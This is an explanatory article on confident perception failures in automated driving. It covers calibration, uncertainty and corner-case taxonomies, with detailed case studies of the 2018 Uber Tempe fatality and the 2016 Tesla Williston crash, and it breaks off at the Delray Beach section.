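# Long-tail corner cases and confident perception failures in automated driving

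## How a driving system perceives the road, and what a confident error is

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle with little or no human action. Engineers and regulators grade these systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. A driver-assistance system (Level 2) steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road. A driverless system (Level 4) needs no human driver, but only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025 within a fixed boundary and widened the boundary as data from local traffic came in. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive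 a whole city trip, but it is still driver assistance because the person at the wheel stays responsible and must be ready to take over at any moment.

When a driver-assistance system misreads the road, the driver has to catch the mistake. A driverless vehicle relies on its own software and, in many fleets, on remote assistance, in which a distant human gives the vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself. These safeguards work best when the system gives some sign of uncertainty, and several fatal crashes have followed misreadings without any such sign.

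### From sensor to steering

In the classical design, a driving system is a chain of separate modules. If a delivery van is standing at the kerb forty metres ahead, the cameras record its outline and colour, the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) returns a cluster of points from its rear doors, and the radar measures how fast the gap is closing. The perception system turns all this into one entry in a list of objects. Detection finds that something occupies that patch of road and draws a three-dimensional box around it, and classification labels it "vehicle". The detector in *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) gives each box a class, a centre, a length, width and height, a heading and a speed, along with a separate estimate of how far the position, size and heading may be off. Such a detector can classify an object with high confidence even when its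 estimate of the object's position is uncertain.

Tracking then links the box to the one from a fraction of a second earlier, so the software treats both as one van with a history. Motion prediction forecasts where the van will go over the next several seconds, including whether it will stay at the kerb or pull out. The planner uses this forecast to choose a path and speed, and the control software turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

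Each stage builds on the output of the one before, including its mistakes. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a combined network for perception and prediction, notes that modular systems have no practical way to correct errors that accumulate from stage to stage, and that the interfaces between stages often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. If the confidence score is left out, the planner receives "vehicle, forty metres, stationary" whether the detector's score was 0.98 or 0.55.

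Since about 2024, much of the industry has moved to end-to-end networks, in which one jointly trained model turns sensor data into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider version 12 of Tesla's software, released in 2024, the company's first true end-to-end system. Joint training lets the network use information that a narrow interface between separate modules would drop. But such a network need not produce a list of objects, and defenders of the modular design argue that separate stages make it easier to find where an error began.

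### What a confidence score measures

The label "vehicle" comes with a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. A classifier first computes a raw score for every class it has, and these can be any numbers at all. Suppose that for the van they are 6 for vehicle, 2 for bicycle and 1 for pedestrian. The usual conversion, the softmax function, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum:

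*p*(class) = exp(score of that class) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The three powers are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the confidence scores round to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01.

The results always add up to 1, so if a horse and cart replaced the van, the classifier would still have to divide its confidence among vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, because it has no "none of these" option. The results also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of −4, −8 and −9 would give the same 0.98, although all three are low. A high softmax score therefore means that one class scored much higher than the others, but not necessarily that the object resembles that class.

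Some detectors add a "background" class or score each class independently, so a strange object can score low on every object class. The software normally deletes candidates that score below a set threshold, and the planner then receives data showing an empty stretch of road.

### Missed, mislabelled or mispredicted

A wrong reading can enter the chain in three ways. First, the detector may miss an object. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of glare from a low sun, which can hide a pedestrian from a camera as it does from a driver. A missed object is not in the list, so it has no confidence score. Misses are common when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who tuned a detector's thresholds on one collection of street images and tested it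 on another. Most of its errors at those thresholds were missed objects.

The detector may also find the object but mislabel it, as it might with a pedestrian in costume, another of Bogdoll and colleagues' examples. It then outputs a score for the wrong label, and that score can be high.

A system can also label an object correctly but forecast its motion wrongly. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small car parked at right angles to its neighbours to fit a short space, so that from a distance it looks like a car driving out into the street. A score of 0.99 for "car" would be justified but would not help, because the mistake is about what the car will do next. Unusual movement takes enough forms that *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues) gives it a separate taxonomy. Prediction software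 can attach probabilities to its forecasts, but most discussions of "overconfidence" are about the class score, which bears directly only on labelling errors.

### Calibration

Such a score can be taken at face value only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is correct. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as P(prediction correct | score = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. To measure how far a model is from meeting it, they sort predictions into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

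They found that the networks of their day were overconfident. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training keeps raising its confidence because that still reduces the loss. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data. With a divisor of 2, the van's raw scores become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the network's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.82. "Vehicle" still has the highest score because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

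Classifiers have changed a great deal since 2017, but the problem persists in driving. Beemelmanns and colleagues found in May 2026 that modern three-dimensional detectors remain poorly calibrated, especially when conditions differ from those in training. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved to new surroundings, adds that the resulting error can mean high scores for wrong detections or low scores for correct ones. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling assume that the road ahead resembles the held-out data, and they apply the same adjustment in sunshine and in heavy snow. Beemelmanns and colleagues got better results, with both cameras and lidar, by varying the correction according to how closely an object's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects. Their method uses anomaly detection, which scores how much an input,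 object or pixel differs from the training data.

A well-calibrated detector can still make systematic errors, because calibration is an average over many predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated detector is wrong about two of every hundred objects to which it gives a confidence of 0.98, and the average would not show whether those two were always the same kind of odd trailer. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such mistakes, in which the researchers calibrated every classifier beforehand so that any errors they found would be systematic and not artefacts of inflated scores. Common classes also dominate the average, which is why Beemelmanns and colleagues computed a separate one for each class. Calibration error also leaves out missed objects, so a detector could have a calibration error of zero while overlooking half the cyclists.

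### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers who want more than a single score usually split uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous or noisy input, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) made this distinction popular in computer vision. Kendall and Gal trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes and mapped both kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty rose along the outlines of objects and far from the camera, where a pixel could belong to either of two things. Epistemic uncertainty rose in visually difficult areas, including a footpath that the network failed to recognise, and aleatoric uncertainty stayed low there. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot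 reveal inputs unlike the training data.

A network can estimate the aleatoric part of its uncertainty as an extra output. To estimate the epistemic part, engineers commonly run several versions of a network on the same image and measure how much their outputs differ. The versions are either separately trained copies or one network with random connections switched off. Benchmarks of strange objects show that this method often fails on them.

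Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as doubt that more data removes, but the data must be of the relevant kind. Young (2026) proves this with a toy problem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at a second place. A million observations at the first place leave the uncertainty about the second unchanged, but one observation at the second removes it. Similarly, another million miles of dry motorway do little for a system that has never encountered a horse and cart; it needs data from roads where carts travel. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself contradictory and needs replacing. The split is still useful for roughly sorting perception errors, as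 long as "more data" means relevant data.

### Corner cases and the long tail

The horse and cart is a corner case, meaning a rare or unusual object, scene or combination of conditions that a driving system may handle wrongly. Bolte and colleagues gave the first formal definition for automated driving in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". Relevance matters because a sofa on the pavement is as odd as one in the lane but much less of a problem. Strictly, an edge case involves one extreme condition, such as very low sun, while a corner case combines several, such as low sun on a wet road with worn markings. Writers on driving mostly use the two terms as synonyms.

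Breitenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted definition of a corner case. They sort corner cases for cameras into five levels by how hard they are to detect in principle, from single pixels up to sequences of images.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the picture |
| Domain | The general surroundings | A car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel and traffic keeps left |
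| Object | A thing absent from the training data | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A tree lies across the road after a storm |
| Scenario | A course of events over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to radar and lidar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021). They regrouped the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers and added a "method layer" for failures that arise inside the model, for instance from gaps in its training data. *ExceptionDrive*, a benchmark from September 2026, still starts from these levels.

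The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The name comes from a chart that ranks situations by frequency, with a few tall bars on the left and a long row of short ones to the right. There is no fixed point where the tail begins, and papers define it differently. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) selected scenes that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving. Two other papers disagree about night driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) finds that 88% of the scenarios in the widely used nuScenes dataset are in daylight, and so counts night driving as long-tail. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) cites nearly the same ratio from the same dataset, seven to one, but classes night driving as common but hard. *nuReasoning* (2026) counts an unusual element only if it makes the car brake, swerve,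 wait or otherwise change what it does. A claim that a system "handles the long tail" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

The disagreement arises because people tend to confuse three properties: a thing can be rare in the world, new to the model, or hard to see. Railway crossings and motorway slip roads are ordinary, but Breitenstein and colleagues list both as corner cases because they suppose that the training data contained none. They also list a rush-hour traffic jam. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to classing jams as anomalies, since the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler work exclusively in jams. These systems drive themselves but can hand control back to the driver. Schmidt and colleagues propose to define a corner case by the training data alone, as an observation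 whose probability under that data is close to zero. Under this definition, fog is a corner case for a model trained only in clear weather, but stops being one once the training set includes fog. The definition is cleaner, but they acknowledge that it leaves out known dangers, such as a child who may run out between parked cars.

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, distinguish "hard" objects, such as a distant or half-hidden car with only a few lidar points on it, from "rare" ones, such as an oddly shaped trailer. They link hardness to aleatoric uncertainty and rarity to epistemic uncertainty, and argue that extra training examples help only with rare objects. A detector trained on all their labelled data reached an average precision (a detection measure that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90 on vehicles between three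 and seven metres in size but only 0.60 on larger ones, even though lorries are among the easiest things on a road to see. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of fitting a box closely around a long vehicle, but it still suggests that good visibility does not guarantee good detection. Software can treat signs of poor visibility in the sensor data as grounds for caution, but a strange object in full daylight may give no such sign.

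A developer can exclude snow from the operational design domain by choosing not to drive in it, but cannot simply exclude such objects, because the company does not control whether a vehicle meets a bear. Bogdoll and colleagues also observe that many corner cases would never appear in a description of the domain.

### Acting as if sure

A confident error is a wrong reading of the road that the system acts on without slowing, warning or asking for help in response to uncertainty. This definition is based on behaviour because crash reports and recall notices seldom disclose detection scores, though a score threshold, say 0.9, would be a more natural criterion. The reports and notices give speeds, the moment of braking, warnings to the driver and occasionally the labels the system assigned to objects, as the federal investigation of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, did. These records can establish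 only that the system acted as if it were sure.

Different events inside the software can produce the same record. The classifier may have given a wrong label a score of 0.98. It may have given that label only 0.55, but the planner received just the object's position and speed, so the vehicle drove on. Or the detector may have missed the object, and the vehicle drove on because its software represented the road as empty. A person in the vehicle's path is in the same danger in each case, but the fixes differ. Recalibration might help if the score was inflated, and passing the planner more information might help if the score was discarded, but neither would help if the detector missed the object.

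The words "on account of doubt" are there because a vehicle can brake for other reasons. If a car first detects an obstacle one second before impact and brakes hard, it is reacting to the obstacle, and its earlier reading still counts as a confident error. The reading does not count as one if the car slows because its labels for something ahead keep changing, asks a remote adviser, or begins a fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over, which a vehicle performs by itself when it judges that it cannot or should not continue. Guo and colleagues described a more modest response to doubt in 2017. If the network cannot confidently predict whether an obstacle is there, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake.

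## Tempe 2018: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Uber intended the system to drive by itself on routes it had mapped in advance, but it was still under development, so an operator sat behind the wheel to take over when it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave investigators the system's log, so the NTSB could list, to a tenth of a second, how the software labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

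Little about the scene was rare. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the report that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70% happen between intersections. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Herzberg was also not especially hard to detect. The road was dry and had street lighting, the log recorded no sensor fault, and lidar supplies its own light. She was difficult to classify because a person walking beside a bicycle has part of a cyclist's outline but moves like a pedestrian, and the software had only four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other" (an unknown object).

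### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. She was walking from left to right and was still where two left-turn lanes begin to form. The log continues as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static |
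| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in the SUV's lane, the planner produced a path that passed her on the right. That path no longer worked 0.3 seconds later, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

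### Why each new label erased her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from a goal and a tracking history, which was a list of the object's earlier positions. The goal depended on the object's label and location, so the software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new.

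After a change of label, the software had only a single position for the object, which gives no speed or direction, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label then held for a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that the object would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV. Neither prediction put Herzberg in front of the SUV. By 1.5 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed her across the road for about four seconds, but the software used none of that movement in its prediction.

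The label "other" made matters worse. The software assigned no goal to these objects and treated them as static, so it counted them as obstacles only if they were already directly in the SUV's path. Assuming an object is static is sensible for a traffic cone, but it is about the least cautious assumption available for an unidentified object that has been moving towards the lane.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal when they were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a mid-block crossing only from a person's observed velocity, and only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, so a single correct label among the wrong ones would have changed little. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers. That goes slightly too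 far, since the NTSB found that the system could identify pedestrians in general. But the system had no expectation that they might cross away from a crosswalk.

This gap is hard to excuse as an unforeseeable corner case. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, PBL argued that any systematic search for hazards would have exposed the unsuitable categories.

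It is less clear whether keeping the history would have saved Herzberg. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a short history and still predicted travel along the lane, apparently because the goal attached to the wrong label outweighed that history. Four seconds of steady sideways movement would have been stronger evidence, but how much weight the software would have given it cannot be determined from the log.

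### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or one that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, a step called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when action suppression began.

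If the danger persisted after the second was over, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually, rather than braking to its limits to soften the impact.

In Tempe, action suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The software calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

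The logged speeds allow a rough calculation of whether braking could have stopped the SUV. When the emergency began, it was moving at 43 mph (19.3 m/s), about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* requires a constant deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, here about 8.4 m/s². The Tempe police calculated that the SUV could average about 9 m/s² on that road. A stop was therefore just possible in theory, but brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it was probably too late to stop before the impact.

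The car could still have slowed considerably, but not within Uber's braking limits. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. Even without action suppression, braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The limit on how fast braking could build up therefore mattered too, although the one-second delay has received more attention.

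### Was it a confident error?

Uber's system had a confident perception failure from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact. It detected Herzberg throughout but mislabelled her and, largely as a result, mispredicted her path. It acted on these errors, and uncertainty about its labels and predictions never led it to slow down or alert the operator.

The SUV slowed slightly before the emergency, from 44.8 to 43.2 mph, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned a path around the pedestrian because it had detected an obstacle, not because it was uncertain what the obstacle was. The alert at 0.2 seconds signaled to the operator that the SUV was starting to slow down.

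Yet there was plenty of evidence that the labels were doubtful. They changed at least five times, not counting the alternation between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. A person watching a shape ahead that looked like a car, then like nothing identifiable, then like a bicycle would probably slow down. Uber's software had no rule for slowing down when the label kept changing. It made each prediction as if the current label were certain, and it discarded the earlier movement data that might have corrected for a wrong label.

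The software's uncertainty about what Herzberg was had no effect on the vehicle's speed. The design accounted for uncertainty at one point, during action suppression, when the software delayed braking in case the emergency was a false alarm.

The NTSB's table gives labels without confidence scores, but later data suggest that the scores could well have been high. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,118 hours of driving recorded by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The most likely class changed for 2.1% of all tracked road users while they were under observation, even though nearly all the probability was almost always on one class. Changes over time can therefore reveal uncertainty that the score in any single frame does not.

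Smoothing the labels over time has limits as a remedy. Ivanovic and colleagues tried a majority vote over half a second, which corrected only 1–3% of the switches because most wrong labels lasted longer. In Tempe, too, "other" once lasted a second and "bicycle" just over one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a stronger method for traffic signs, which locks in a label once the evidence is consistent and then ignores frames classed as "unknown". This suits signs, which do not change into something else. In Herzberg's case, a lock might have preserved her tracking history, but it might also have locked in the label "vehicle" and so hidden the switching, the one visible sign that something was wrong.

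Engineers can instead treat instability itself as a fault. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites Tempe as a reason for writing formal requirements for perception. One requirement is violated if a cyclist's label changes to pedestrian in a later frame. The usual measures miss such changes because they score each frame separately. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) counts a drop in confidence after an initial rise, in simulated rain at night, as a sign of unsafe perception. Unstable labels still occur. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a Cruise robotaxi classified a pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before hitting her in San Francisco in 2023.

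Another approach passes uncertainty about an object's class on to motion prediction. Ivanovic and colleagues gave their prediction network the full list of class probabilities instead of only the most likely class. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared that network with a nearly identical one that ignores class probabilities. On recordings from Tokyo with genuinely uncertain labels, the network that used the probabilities had an average error of 0.63 metres for the best of five three-second predictions, against 0.72 metres for the other network.

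Shah and colleagues also report that the network improved driving in simulation, but this is weaker evidence for the method because the simulated scenarios came from a dataset without class probabilities. They add that most automated vehicles still do not capture the uncertainty in what they perceive.

### The operator and the other safeguards

Uber relied on the operator to catch errors of this kind. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The SUV was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

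The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all stemming from a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In 2019, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

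The NTSB's analysis makes the operator's lapse look less like an isolated failing. According to the NTSB, humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. An operator also has no particular reason to look up when the system doesn't signal uncertainty. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per vehicle to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras that filmed operators.

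Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. Emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of the simulations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

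The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track. At the Tempe SUV's speed, a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

### What Uber changed, and what it claimed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each vehicle. By then it had changed each of the design choices described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact, raised the limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ on how fast braking could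 build up, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

By the same rough calculation as before, the braking changes alone would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 23 mph, even if the software had still recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. This assumes that the car started braking at once and increased its deceleration to 7 m/s² under the new build-up limit.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and correctly predicted that she would cross. Uber also said it would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, in time to prevent the crash.

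The claim is plausible, since 88 metres is about four times the distance needed to stop from that speed by braking hard. But Uber ran the test itself, after its engineers had six months to study the crash. The new version also included other changes and got the label right, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped while the label was still wrong. Nor does it show how the system would handle other unusual pedestrians.

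### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber said it held back the brakes because its software sometimes registered hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have produced unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gives Uber's stated aim as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

This concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard when nothing is in its way may be hit from behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test vehicle. The records do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

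The choice can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *M* the harm from failing to brake for a real one, and *F* the harm from braking for a false one. Braking is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of hitting someone exceeds about 0.1%. A car following this rule would brake constantly if its detector produced many weak false alarms. The same problem limits anomaly detectors. Developers can improve the detector, accept more stops, or have the car wait for more evidence before braking.

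Uber chose to have the system wait a second before responding to a hazard. A false object caused by a sensor glitch may disappear in that time, so waiting can remove many false alarms. But at 43 mph, the car also gets about 19 metres closer to a real hazard. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable from a technical perspective in a system under development. It objected to Uber combining the suppression with a refusal to brake to soften a crash and with the removal of other safeguards. Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the suppression, but the system did not alert the operator when it began.

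The fear of false alarms also does not justify Uber's other braking rule. After the one-second delay, the software would brake up to its limits if that could prevent the collision, but not if it could only make the collision less severe. The software had already checked the hazard by then, and a false alarm is no more likely when a crash is unavoidable than when braking can prevent it.

Early press reports gave false alarms a larger role than the log supports. In May, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Crash* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that the software had detected Herzberg but decided that it "didn't need to react right away". According to the original leak, Uber had tuned the system too far towards ignoring harmless objects such as plastic bags. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, on the blog 4brad, pointed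 out that the NTSB had not found this. The software had mistaken Herzberg for things that posed no threat, such as a vehicle in another lane, rather than dismissing her as a false detection. Concern about false alarms affected only the last 1.2 seconds, as the software had no alarm to suppress in the 4.4 seconds before that.

Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in hard braking for false hazards after removing action suppression, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. At the same deceleration, stopping from 45 mph takes more than three times the distance, so the software must react to objects farther away, where the sensors provide less detail for telling real hazards from false ones.

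## Trailers, articulated buses and a towed pickup, 2016–2023

Concern about false alarms also shaped automatic braking in cars sold to the public. By 2016, Tesla was selling Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane. Two drivers using Autopilot died in Florida, one in 2016 and one in 2019, when their cars drove into the sides of trucks crossing the road. In 2023, driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo ran into a bus and a towed pickup, respectively. The cars' software had detected both vehicles but mispredicted how they would move. These collisions injured nobody, and the companies' recall filings describe the errors in unusual detail.

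### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. An oncoming truck with a refrigerated semitrailer turned left across its path. The car struck the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown. The weather was clear, and the sun was high and behind the car.

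The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) says that nothing in the car's data indicated that its software had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow the car. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither activated. This was a plain case of confident error, because the software had apparently missed the trailer altogether and so produced no label or score that could have looked doubtful.

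The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls in the United States, also investigated. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), estimates that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car covered about 230 metres in that time. Autopilot's cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), enough to stop a car from that speed in about 112 metres. Moderate braking would have stopped the car in time if the software had recognised the trailer soon after it came into view.

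Brown did not brake either. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, and his last recorded action was to raise the set speed almost two minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable causes were the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

### What the camera and radar could recognise

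Tesla's first explanation, in a statement quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky".

According to NHTSA's report, the camera's image processor, a Mobileye EyeQ3 chip, used a large set of images of vehicles' rear ends to help classify vehicles. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset, so the camera system might not have treated it as a threat even against a dark background.

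The radar had a different limitation because its designers had built it to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Automotive radar measures how quickly the gap to an object is closing, and a truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed toward or away from the car. Its echo therefore resembles that of a bridge or road sign, and a car that braked for every bridge would be dangerous.

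The emergency braking also required the camera and the radar to agree. Such a rule reduces false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reported an obstacle 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, both would do so only 0.01% of the time. But the rule also increases misses. Two sensors that each detect 90% of real obstacles, again independently, would both detect only 81% of them. And if either sensor cannot recognise a certain kind of obstacle, the car will never brake for it. Neither of Tesla's sensors was built to recognise the side of a crossing trailer.

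Tesla was not unusual in this. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking to handle crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path. This suggests the failure at Williston did not depend on the trailer being white and the sky bright.

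A research project by a group of carmakers had already reported in 2011 that braking systems could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles. Such a vehicle is in the sensors' field of view only briefly before impact, and software sensitive enough to react to it would also brake unnecessarily more often.

A truck crossing the road ahead was an ordinary sight in the United States, and a corner case only for software that had been trained to recognise vehicles from behind. The NTSB cites a study of 17 types of heavy-truck crash, in which vehicles crossing at junctions without signals accounted for more than 15% of the total cost.

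### Why it happened again at Delray Beach

In September 2016, Tesla announced a software update that gave radar a larger role. In its announcement, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), Tesla explained that when a road rises towards an overhead sign, the sign can look like an object on a collision course. To address this, its cars would record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla could add it to a "whitelist" of harmless objects. Fortune (2016) reported that the new software would also follow objects over time instead of judging a single snapshot, because even the concave bottom of a drinks can may look large and dangerous to radar.

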